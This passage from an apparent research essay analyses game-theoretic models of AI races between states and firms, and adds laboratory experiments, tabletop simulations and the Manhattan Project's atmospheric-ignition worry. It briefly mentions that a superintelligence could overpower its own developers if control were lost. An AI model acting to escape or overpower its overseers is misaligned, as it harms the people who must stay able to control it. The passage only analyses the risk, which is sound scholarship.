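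Luck also affects whether public information is more dangerous than private information. In one example, with an e of 0.9 and a μ of 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is more dangerous only when m is above about 6. When capabilities are public, states that turn out to be far apart compete less, while states that turn out to be close cut safety to get in front. When luck plays a large part, a small cut in safety no longer decides the race, so close rivals become much more careful. Under private information, much of the danger comes from weak states, whose behavior changes less as decisiveness falls. High decisiveness alone does not make public information more dangerous, since public information can be safer even in the original model.

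Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built intercontinental missiles rapidly, then learned in 1961 that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had four. The case shows a state racing because it wrongly thought it was behind, but it is weak evidence for the model, which is about cuts to safety, not the number of weapons.

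They suggest that decisiveness is low in the early stages of a technology, when nobody knows which approach will work, and rises as the remaining steps become clear. Competitors act on their beliefs about decisiveness. If governments accept exaggerated claims that progress in AI will be fast and certain, they may cut safety for an advantage that doing so would not bring.

The paper separates two sources of enmity. One is an existing rivalry. The United States would presumably have taken fewer risks to build the atomic bomb first if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. The other is how much the technology would change the balance of power. Even bitter enemies have little reason to take risks to build a new fighter jet first, since the loser would be only slightly worse off. But in a highly decisive race, the risk can be close to its maximum even at fairly low enmity. The same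 is true if the loser's own tests can cause a catastrophe, and the two conditions together are worse than either alone.

The paper's result about types of government also depends on enmity, because a state that minds catastrophe less has a higher e. The paper assumes that autocracies mind it less, partly because democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. The conclusion that autocracies make races more dangerous therefore depends on an assumption about their values that the model does not test.

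### When a wider lead lowers the risk

Roussel and colleagues examine the gap between two states that can either pause or race at a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state that races against a pausing rival improves its chance of winning. If the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is low, their formulas give the following risks:

| Enmity | States level | Leader ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
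| Below 0.10 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 to 0.22 | 0% or 15% | 0% |
| 0.22 to 0.39 | 0% or 15% | 6% |
| 0.39 to 0.43 | 15% | 6% |
| Above 0.43 | 15% | 15% |

Where two figures appear, the states may either both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other. A lead removes this uncertainty but does not always make the outcome safer. When e is 0.3, equals who trust each other can both pause. With a lead of 0.2, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake and races. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". It is safer than when equals both race, but more dangerous than when they both pause.

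When enmity (e) is above 0.43, a lead of 0.2 makes no difference, because the leader fears defeat too much to pause. With a lead of 0.5, the leader would pause at any e up to 1. The laggard might still race, but it would win so rarely that the risk would stay below 0.5%.

In both the static and dynamic models, a very large lead is fairly safe, provided that the leader uses it to be careful. The models differ on smaller leads between bitter rivals. In Roussel and colleagues' model, such a lead does no harm, since equals would race anyway. In Stafford and colleagues' model, it can be much more dangerous than equality, because the laggard has less knowledge and so takes larger risks. A country trying to build a commanding lead over a capable and hostile rival may have to hold a smaller one first, and it cannot be sure for how long.

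Efforts to widen a lead could also increase the rival's enmity. If the lead (Δ) grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while the rival's enmity (e) rises from 0.4 to 0.8, Δ/e falls from 0.5 to 0.375, so the leader is less safe despite its larger lead.

Stafford and colleagues consider whether other countries should help a dangerous laggard catch up, or help the leader get so far ahead that the laggard gives up. They think it may be more effective to build institutions that reduce enmity. Aschenbrenner doubts that a treaty could hold in a close race. He also sees a danger in leaving the loser desperate, since China might try to sabotage American AI by force. Once an American victory is clear, he would have the United States promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. If China believed such a promise early enough, it would have less reason to gamble.

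## Whether a worse catastrophe restrains the race

A competitor that comes to see catastrophe as worse has lower enmity, because e is how bad losing would be relative to catastrophe. In the models described so far, lower enmity never increases the danger. Leaders who learned that unsafe AI would be more destructive than they had thought should therefore become more careful. Tan, however, calculates that the size of a shared catastrophe makes no difference to the decision to deploy. Roussel and colleagues find that if losing control of AI would be bad enough, pausing is in each state's own interest.

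### One race with two answers

Both results can come from the same numbers. Suppose that two states can each race or pause. The winner gains 10, the loser gains nothing, and a catastrophe costs each of them 100. If either state races, a catastrophe follows with probability 0.3. A state that races against a pausing rival always wins, and if both do the same thing, each has an even chance. If both pause, one of them still builds the AI eventually, but safely. A state can then expect these payoffs:

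| | Rival races | Rival pauses |
|---|---|---|
| State races | −26.5 | −23 |
| State pauses | −30 | 5 |

If the rival races, the danger lowers the state's payoff by 30 whatever the state does. Racing also gives it an even chance of winning 10 in the 70% of cases where nothing goes wrong, which is worth 3.5, so the state races. If the rival pauses, racing guarantees victory but creates a danger that would not otherwise exist, so the state pauses. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria, one in which both sides race and one in which both pause.

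Whether a worse catastrophe restrains the state depends on what it expects its rival to do. If the catastrophe is ten times worse, a loss of 1,000, the advantage of racing against a racing rival stays at 3.5. Against a pausing rival, the advantage of pausing grows from 28 to 298.

If the catastrophe costs less than about 6.7, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. At a cost of 5, for example, a state whose rival pauses gets 5.5 by racing and 5 by pausing. Both states therefore race and get 2 each. This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, because both would be better off if neither raced. Above 6.7, the race becomes a *trust dilemma*, also called a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to pause if it expects the other to pause.

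### How the catastrophe cancels out

In Tan's model, two states compete to deploy an AGI worth V, and deploying it costs I. The AGI is safe with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. The loser gets a share S of the value, and a catastrophe costs each state D. Deploying first is worth

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and letting the rival deploy first is worth

SπV − (1 − π)D

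The expected cost of catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both expressions and cancels out when the state compares them. The state therefore deploys as soon as V exceeds

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

however large D is. If S is 0, π is 0.7 and I is 1, this happens when the AGI is worth about 1.4. But if D is 100, deploying is better than a world in which nobody deploys only when the AGI is worth more than about 44. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region". Doubling D to 200 raises the upper limit to about 87 and leaves the lower one where it was, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

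A state that deploys in this region expects to lose by deploying, but to lose more if its rival deploys instead. The economist Wioletta Dziuda gives the same explanation for companies in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. She says a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

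The argument assumes that if one state holds back, the other deploys at the same moment and with the same risk. Tan defends this assumption as a description of a race already under way, and contrasts it with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that holds back survives. In a standoff, D does not cancel out, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, by contrast, likens the AI race to a nuclear standoff. Each side in the standoff gets 0 if neither strikes, −2 if it alone strikes, −4 if both strike and −5 if it waits and the other strikes, so it wants to strike only if it expects the other to. In both Tan's analysis and the essay's, a state should respond to each choice by its rival in the same way, but the two analyses start from different expectations of what the rival will do.

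A worse catastrophe can speed up the race if a state thinks its rival is less careful. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium", equal to D multiplied by the difference between the two sides' probabilities of being safe. Those who most fear catastrophe and most trust their own precautions would therefore have the strongest reason to race. If the rival's AI in the earlier example has a 35% chance of causing a catastrophe, compared with 30% for the state's own, the advantage of racing when the rival also races rises from 3.5 to 6. If the catastrophe costs 1,000, it rises to 28.5.

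Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster (a "warning shot") would not slow the race unless it led governments to change the payoffs, for example by making developers liable. This prediction depends on the rival's behavior staying the same. But a disaster that frightened both governments could give each a reason to expect the other to pause, and then the size of the catastrophe would matter again.

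### When pausing serves a state's own interest

Roussel and colleagues let the states' expectations vary and sort the results into four "worlds":

- **Preemption:** both states race.
- **Trust:** both pause if each trusts the other to do so, and otherwise both race.
- **Safe Harmony:** each state pauses even if its rival races.
- **Subversion:** the leader pauses and the laggard races, as described earlier.

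Subversion requires a gap in capability. For two equally capable states and a 15% risk from racing, the world depends on C, the cost of catastrophe in safe wins:

| World | Winner takes all | Winner's advantage reduced to 0.7 | Winner takes all, more uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Below 1.6 | Below 0.8 | Below 0.8 |
| Trust | 1.6 to 8.9 | 0.8 to 5.9 | 0.8 to 2.2 |
| Safe Harmony | Above 8.9 | Above 5.9 | Above 2.2 |

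When the winner's advantage is smaller, a state gains less by overtaking its rival, so a milder catastrophe is enough to make it pause. The boundaries in the first two columns correspond to the values of e given earlier for level states, 0.39 and 0.10. Technological uncertainty also encourages restraint, because racing then does less to secure victory.

Safe Harmony seems to contradict Tan, since each state pauses even against a racing rival. The difference is that a pausing state can still win in this model. At low uncertainty, it wins 18% of the time, and when it wins, its AI is safe. Pausing therefore lowers the overall risk of catastrophe from 15% to about 12%. If the catastrophe is bad enough, this reduction is worth more to the state than a better chance of victory.

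As uncertainty falls toward zero, the pausing state's chance of winning does too, and the cost needed for Safe Harmony grows without limit. Tan's result is therefore this model's extreme case, in which a pausing state cannot win. Even in that case, Trust is possible if C exceeds about 2.3. The worked example above is the same case with a 30% risk instead of 15%.

A more dangerous race makes a joint pause easier to sustain but a lone pause harder to justify. If racing carried a 30% risk at low uncertainty, Trust would begin at a C of only 0.6, but Safe Harmony would not begin until about 21. A lone pause is harder to justify because, in the model, a state that skips more precautions also gains more speed, so a pausing rival is less likely to beat it.

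Roussel and colleagues argue that people have come to see losing control of AI as a worse outcome since 2023. They cite an open letter calling for a pause, which has more than 30,000 signatures, along with opinion polls and a declaration on AI risks by 28 countries. This is weak evidence. Polls on whether AI threatens humanity provide little information about how people weigh a catastrophe against victory, and leaders may have come to value victory more over the same period. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that a government facing an election may make short-term choices against its country's long-term interest.

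### Whether one state's restraint makes anyone safer

The models give different results for a lone pause mainly because it reduces the danger in some and not in others. In the worked example, if a pausing state had a 20% chance of beating a racing rival and its AI would be safe, pausing would be worth −22, compared with −26.5 for racing. The state would also prefer to pause if a second racer added enough to the risk. For example, if the risk were 26% with one racer and 30% with two, pausing would be worth −26.

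The worse the catastrophe, the smaller the reduction in risk needed to justify restraint. If the loss from a catastrophe is 100, pausing is better when it lowers the risk by more than 3.5 percentage points, and if the loss is 1,000, that threshold falls to 0.35 points. Tan's cancellation is exact only if restraint has no effect on the risk.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe a race between two firms in which restraint can reduce the danger, because the danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, only racing is an equilibrium. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or keep pace with safety research. When the danger is high, constant racing is not an equilibrium. A leading firm then gains by slowing down for a while, even if its rival never does, because nobody has an AI too advanced to be safe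 until the rival catches up.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. In a comment under the essay, its author points out that if the loser's AI could too, then at high levels of risk each side might do best to pause regardless of what the other did, because a second project would add its own danger.

### Reckless competition for a small prize

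In Polborn's model, the most reckless player sets the risk for everyone, so whether the size of the catastrophe affects a player's decision depends on how careful it is compared with its rival. The more careful player can loosen the restrictions on its technology to make it more powerful without adding any danger, so the size of the catastrophe does not affect its decision, as in Tan's model. Once the two are equally careful, any further loosening adds to the risk, so the size of the catastrophe does affect the decision.

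If the risk rises steadily as players loosen their restrictions, the safest equilibrium for two players has a probability of catastrophe of

αv / (αv + 4 + 2v)

Here, v is the value of winning divided by the cost of catastrophe, and α is the decisiveness of the contest. When α is 3, a player whose technology is 10% more powerful than its rival's wins 57% of the time. When α is 30, it wins 95% of the time. The formula gives these risks:

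| Cost of catastrophe | α = 3 | α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times the prize | 7% | 42% |
| 100 times the prize | 0.7% | 7% |

The top row uses the same stakes as the worked example. The players value victory at a tenth of what they would lose in a catastrophe, yet they run a 42% risk of catastrophe in a decisive contest.

A worse catastrophe makes the players more cautious, but the risk falls by a smaller factor than the harm grows. When α is 30, making the catastrophe ten times worse cuts the risk to about a sixth, so the expected loss still rises from about 4 times the prize to about 7 times. Polborn also proves that a decisive enough contest leads every player to drop all its restrictions, however small the prize.

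*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar result for companies that divide their resources between speed and safety. Once the number of companies passes a critical level, they race even though each expects to lose from achieving AGI. Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies makes the race more dangerous in this model, whereas in Polborn's earlier model two competitors could be the most dangerous number.

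### When the dilemma becomes a problem of trust

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organization RAND, give a general test for which kind of game the race is. Each of two countries develops AGI at either a normal or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost c. A country at the normal pace has a probability x, below one half, of beating an accelerating rival. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if

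(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The left side is a country's average gain from accelerating when its rival does not. If A is 10, B is 0 and x is 0.2, the gain is 3. If c is greater than 3, the race becomes a coordination game, also called a trust dilemma.

If its rival accelerates, a country bears the cost c whatever it does, so c does not affect its choice, just as D does not in Tan's model. Unlike Roussel and colleagues, Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries bear the full cost even if the slower one wins. They acknowledge that the game would change if two accelerating countries created more danger than one.

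They also consider a race that may last many rounds, with both countries earning money from ordinary AI in the meantime. Suppose A, B and x are as before but c is only 1, so accelerating alone brings a net gain of 2. Both countries can still keep to the normal pace if it earns them more in each round than accelerating would. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any round, an extra 0.22 per round is enough. If the chance is 50%, it takes an extra 2, so restraint is harder to sustain when AGI seems near.

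Models that leave out the catastrophe tend to produce a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* justifies the omission by arguing that domination by a rival is an immediate threat and misaligned AI a future one. Leaders who think this way might race even if they expected the eventual catastrophe to be enormous. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Adding new weapons and possible preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse, but adding the growing risk of a catastrophe could make cooperation possible.

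In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the reasons people give for racing to superintelligence also make the race a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer that nobody build superintelligence and would build it only if it expected others to. If superintelligence would let one country overpower all others, a rival might attack the project before it was finished. An AI that powerful could also overpower its own developers if they lost control of it, and the few people in charge of it could overthrow democracy at home. Katzke and Futerman add that states could cooperate without perfect verification, because the more states prefer joint restraint to a race, the less they need to trust each other.

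The worked example supports this last point. A state should pause if it thinks that its rival is likely enough to pause, and the probability it needs falls as the catastrophe gets worse:

| Cost of catastrophe | Confidence needed that the rival will pause |
|---|---|
| 10 | 78% |
| 100 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 1% |

The prospect of a worse catastrophe can restrain a state that is unsure whether its rival will race, but not one that is certain its rival will.

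Whether a state should hold back depends more on how much it would lose by racing alone than on the gap between joint restraint and a joint race. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, joint restraint is worth 10 to each state and a joint race is worth 1. A lone racer presumably gets 2 and its victim 0, although their table, read in the usual order, has these two reversed. A state then needs to be about 11% confident that its rival will hold back before restraint is the better choice. If joint restraint were worth 100 and racing alone 99, the gap would be far wider, but the state would need 50% confidence. A shared catastrophe increases the loss from racing alone, which is why the conclusion holds in the worked example.

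The worse defeat would be, the more a state must also trust its rival before it will pause. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* assumes that nobody builds the AI if both sides pause, and that a side racing alone always wins. How bad losing is therefore doesn't affect whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma, but it does affect how a state responds to a rival that might race. Suppose that winning is worth 1, catastrophe is worth -99 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%. If losing is worth -1, a state will pause only if it sees at least a 9% chance that its rival will pause too. If losing is worth -50, that chance must be at least 72%.

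In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control. It therefore goes ahead. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% confident that China would not build one, which would require very good verification. If it considered losing control ten times as bad as a Chinese victory, and China's system also carried a 10% risk of loss of control, 47% confidence would be enough.

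Katzke and Futerman assume without argument that states want to survive, not to dominate. Such a state gains nothing by racing against a rival that has stopped. But suppose a state also values supremacy for its own sake, and racing carries a 10% risk of a catastrophe, which it values at −100. If it values supremacy at more than about 11 on the same scale, it will race even if it is certain its rival will pause.

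## What experiments and simulations show

The models assume that competitors know the stakes and weigh them correctly, but real people may do neither. Evidence on how people behave comes from a laboratory race, role-played crises and studies of contests unrelated to AI.

### A race for two pounds

The most direct test is *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han. They paired strangers online and asked each to play a company racing for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more each round, whatever the opponent did. From the fifth round onward, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further by the end won 100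 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which wiped out all the player's earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by the group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. A loser kept the small sums earned in each round.

The game comes from a model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). When the prize is large and near, and recklessness makes a player 1.5 times as fast, everyone would be better off if all players were careful whenever the maximum risk is above 33%. But players who copy the most successful strategy stay reckless until the maximum reaches 78%. A maximum of 60% lies between these thresholds and one of 90% lies above both, so if the model is right, people will be much more careful at 90% than at 60%.

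Fernández Domingos and Han had registered in advance the prediction that players would take more care when the danger was greater, but players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups. The researchers had also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, would affect how they played, but this prediction failed too. In a group added later, with a maximum risk of 10%, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, so danger made some difference, but not much.

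Players in the 90% group therefore accepted more danger for the same prize. A winner who chose Unsafe 56% of the time had a 50% chance of losing everything in that group, compared with 34% in the 60% group. That players did not respond to the higher risk is not evidence for Tan's argument that the harm from a catastrophe cancels out, because here a player could escape the danger by losing.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in the choices of 338 players from the second round onward. The clearest was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. The coefficients for this effect were 0.61 to 0.64 in the fullest regressions, enough to raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. The coefficient fell to 0.28 and narrowly missed statistical significance in the type of regression the researchers had preregistered, which allows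 some pairs to be more reckless than others throughout. Some of the apparent response to the opponent may therefore come from lasting differences between pairs.

The evidence that falling behind makes players take more risks is weaker than the paper's title suggests. In an analysis that adjusted for the player's first move, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter (p = 0.048). Without that adjustment, the p-value rose to 0.113. Both results apply only when both players had just chosen Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimates are slightly in the opposite direction. The effect of position is also hard to separate from that of past choices, because players who choose Unsafe move faster and so tend to be ahead.

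The experiment did not vary enmity. In a typical race, winning was worth somewhat more than 100 units, losing between 5 and 20, and a setback nothing, which makes e about 0.9 in every group. Distrust played no part, since a rival's setback did not harm the player. People who matched an opponent's Unsafe move may have wanted to stay in contention for the prize, or may just have been imitating or retaliating. The researchers would have had to give the loser part of the prize in some groups to find out whether people would react less if losing were less bad. They recommend reducing competitive pressure but acknowledge that they kept it constant throughout.

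Han and colleagues report that their theoretical results hold when a setback hurts all the racers, but nobody has tested this with people playing the same game. Shared danger might make players more careful, because recklessness could also ruin someone else, or less careful, because holding back would no longer guarantee their own safety.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the race. The table shows the share of Unsafe moves made by people and by five of the models, and the share predicted by an evolutionary model in which successful strategies spread by imitation. The figures for people exclude the first round.

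| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |
| Evolutionary prediction | 99% | 98% | 2% |

The Gemini models chose Unsafe less often as the risk rose. Claude Opus 5 changed more sharply, choosing Unsafe almost always at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest. People showed nothing close to the drop in Unsafe choices that the evolutionary model predicts between 60% and 90% risk.

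People also differed from one another much more than repeated runs of the same language model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of each race into 11 common patterns of play. People used all 11, while three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's races and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. Averages can hide such differences. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe 54% of the time in the first five rounds, close to the human 56%, but its moves were hard to predict from the opponent's previous move.

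For people, that move was the best of the available predictors. It carried 48% of the weight in a statistical model that predicted each choice from the previous moves, the gap between players, the maximum risk and the round number. But the model's balanced accuracy was only 54%, compared with 50% for guessing, so it left most of what people did in this race unexplained.

Instructions had a much larger effect on the language models. When Pham and colleagues assigned a model the most risk-tolerant of six personalities instead of the least, its share of Unsafe moves rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. Among people, measured attitudes to risk made almost no difference.

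The language models may not have understood the game. In a separate test, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly, but worked out how a move would change the race only 22% of the time. The language models' results are therefore a poor substitute for evidence about people, though they could matter if companies or governments let such models advise them in a real race.

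One part of the study came close to varying enmity. Some prompts described an executive who believed that rival companies do better through mutual restraint, and others described one who believed that companies gain only at each other's expense. However, the published results cover only the personalities that differ in risk tolerance.

### Role-played races

In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, small teams play the American and Chinese governments and leading AI companies. Each turn, they choose policies and divide their research effort without knowing what the others are doing, and they can keep their own choices secret. If a team deploys the most advanced AI in the game, a dice roll helps determine whether it is safe. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between 2020 and 2024.

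No team in those games delayed deployment because of an imminent danger, although the facilitator almost always explicitly offered the choice. Teams playing companies urged governments to take safety seriously but often neglected it themselves. In the few games where teams agreed to slow down or develop the AI jointly, at least one team often broke the agreement. Restraint was more feasible earlier. Some teams paused before reaching AGI, and those games often ended better.

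In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Most of the models described so far leave this out because they let a losing state respond only by going faster. According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the losing side feels justified in attacking because it sees the rival's AI as a threat to its existence. This extreme enmity can cause a disaster even if the leader's AI is perfectly safe. The facilitators came to believe that a promise to respect the loser's independence is often necessary for a good outcome, and they grew more willing to accept a Chinese victory on such terms. But they did not run matched games with and without a promise, so they cannot say how much difference it makes.

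A more basic weakness of the games as evidence is that players lose nothing real when the dice go badly. The rules also give each team conditions for victory, which encourages players to finish the race. The facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and drew the lessons themselves, and standard written records exist for only 17 of the 43 games. In a Paris session described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely. Such a consequence reflects the moderator's judgment, so it is not independent evidence of what China would do.

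The players' backgrounds might have made them unusually cautious. At least 39 of the games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so, and five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, whose members tend to worry about AI. Yet even these players never held back at the last moment. However, a player who knows the danger well may still deploy to see how the story ends.

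In RAND's exercises, participants played advisers to the American president. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarizes six runs of a scenario in which China launches a $200 billion program to build AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has reached AGI and asks the government for support. Participants who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity favored countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who emphasized safety were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with China.

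This is roughly what the models would predict. But the participants already had their own opinions, and someone who wanted to confront China might play down other dangers to justify it. Participants also disagreed about how long the first country to reach AGI would keep its advantage, and those who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response. RAND's Girven, whose team ran 52 sessions using nine scenarios in a year, describes the aim as "not prediction but preparedness".

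### Rivalry and risk in other contests

Experiments on contests outside AI offer more support for the idea that people gamble when they are losing. In earlier work that Fernández Domingos and Han review, participants often took greater risks when they had little chance of winning or when the winner took more of the reward. The effect varied with the rules, the participants and their previous results. Competition alone may not make people take more risks. Hangen, Elliot and Jamieson, in *The Opposing Processes Model of Competition*, randomly assigned 115 people to compete or not while playing a card game that measures risk-taking, and found no overall difference between the groups. They propose that competition makes some people eager to win and others anxious to avoid losing, and that these reactions have opposite effects on risk-taking.

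A study of American football comes closer to testing enmity, because it compares opponents whom a team especially wants to beat with opponents who matter less. On fourth down, a team has one last attempt to keep the ball. It can kick the ball away or try to gain the remaining yards, but if it tries and fails, the opponent takes over at that spot. *Going for It on Fourth Down* (To, Kilduff and colleagues, 2018) draws on professional teams' play-by-play records and a laboratory experiment, and concludes that rivalry increases risk-taking. The records covered more than 2,000 games from 2002 to 2010, according to Eller College of Management's *Going up Against a Rival Makes us Take More Risks* (2018).

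This suggests that who the opponent is can affect how much risk people take, apart from what they stand to win. But a failed gamble in football only makes defeat more likely. It cannot ruin both teams, which would be worse than defeat, so the game cannot show whether a team would risk shared ruin to deny its rival a victory.

No published experiment appears to have varied how much players mind a rival's victory while a disaster threatens them all. Researchers could do this by changing the laboratory race slightly, so that a setback wipes out both players' earnings and the loser of a safe race receives a share of the prize that differs between groups. Ignoring the small payments in each round, e would be 0.8 if the loser received 20% as much as the winner, and 0.5 if the loser received half as much. To separate hostility from money, researchers could also keep the payments the same and match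 some players with people they regard as rivals.

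## The atomic bomb and other cases of shared danger accepted to beat an enemy

For a few months in 1942, some of the scientists designing the American atomic bomb thought it might destroy all life on Earth. The United States was at war with Nazi Germany, and they feared Germany would build the bomb first. The Manhattan Project, as the American program became known, is the best-documented case of people weighing the risk of a shared catastrophe against the risk of an enemy's victory.

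### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

That summer, a small group of physicists met at Berkeley to discuss nuclear weapons. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion would release energy, and if it released enough to make the surrounding nitrogen fuse too, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. The hydrogen in seawater raised a similar worry.

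Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to consult his superior, Arthur Compton. *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) reports that the two men concluded they needed further experiments to rule out the danger. *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022) quotes Compton's later recollection that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

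Hans Bethe, who later led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, had meanwhile calculated that the reaction was "incredibly unlikely". In a 1991 interview that Horgan (2015) published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that his calculation soon satisfied Teller and Oppenheimer. Teller then asked the physicist Emil Konopinski for a fuller analysis. Konopinski compared how fast fusion would heat the air with how fast the hot air would lose energy as X-rays. The losses were always greater, so the reaction would die out. Konopinski, Teller and a colleague summarized the argument in a secret report in 1946, a year after the first test.

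Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the calculations relied on an estimate based on the nuclei's size. Wiescher and Langanke therefore think the physicists could not rule out igniting the atmosphere when they tested the first bomb on July 16, 1945. Bethe remembered being completely certain that it would not ignite, and worrying only that the bomb would fizzle. Enrico Fermi took bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire, which Bethe described as a joke to relieve the tension.

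Experiments in the 1950s showed that nitrogen fuses even less readily than the calculations had assumed. Batzel (1975), in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe*, reported a further check by the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory. The laboratory assumed a 375-megaton explosion and reactions far stronger than any measured. Even then, the burning air would have added less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy before the reactions stopped.

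The physicists were right, but Ord doubts that they had checked carefully enough. Secrecy ruled out external review, and they had a motive to find that a weapon their country wanted was safe. In 1954, Los Alamos scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield 5 megatons. It yielded three times as much because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would not add to the explosion. Ord suggests that the Manhattan Project could have asked one team to make the strongest case against proceeding and another to analyze the danger independently.

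Emery-Xu and colleagues describe the episode as a trade-off between safety and speed, and write that Teller urged the government to delay. Bethe's account gives little support to this, since the calculations began at once and quickly reassured Teller. Compton and Oppenheimer had wanted experimental measurements, but the project tested its bomb without them, which is better evidence of a trade-off.

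### Compton's three in a million

According to a 1959 magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck wrote after talking to Compton, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million", and the calculated figure was slightly lower. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the passage. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is about nine times smaller than the one in Buck's text.

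Bethe rejected the number. After the physicist H. C. Dudley repeated it in a 1975 article, Bethe replied that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" but simply impossible. Comparing heating and cooling rates does not produce a probability, so it is hard to see where the number came from. It might have expressed Compton's confidence in the calculation, but Castle Bravo suggests that nobody should have been that confident.

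If the limit was real, it implies an extremely low enmity. If Germany would certainly have won had the United States stopped, and a German bomb would have been safe, then the highest acceptable risk equals e, so e is 0.000003. If stopping would have given Germany only a 10% chance of victory, the same limit implies an e of 0.00003.

Compton probably did not mean this literally. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, and three millionths of that is about 7,000. If the catastrophe is measured only by the deaths of people then alive, his number implies that a Nazi victory was no worse than 7,000 deaths, in a war that killed tens of millions. Compton may have been counting future generations too, which would make the end of humanity far worse. More likely, nobody worked out what the number implied. The remark about slavery is better evidence of Compton's values, because it clearly treats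 a Nazi victory as preferable to extinction. It shows that e was below 1 and suggests that it was far below, but does not establish how far.

The remark also assumes that the United States could prevent the catastrophe by stopping. As Ord points out, a German bomb could have ignited the atmosphere just as well as an American one. Whether nitrogen burns does not depend on how careful the builder is. If Germany had been bound to test a bomb anyway, American restraint would have protected nobody, as in Tan's model. Both enemies would have benefited from knowing whether the atmosphere would ignite, although the United States could hardly have shared that knowledge without revealing its project.

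The Germans had a similar worry. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a nuclear chain reaction might continue out of control, and getting no final answer. Hitler was "plainly not delighted" by the idea, though he also joked about it. Germany had mostly given up on a bomb by 1942, but Inside Science attributes this largely to logistics, so Germany's giving up is weak evidence that fear of catastrophe restrained anyone.

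### Why the project outlived the German threat

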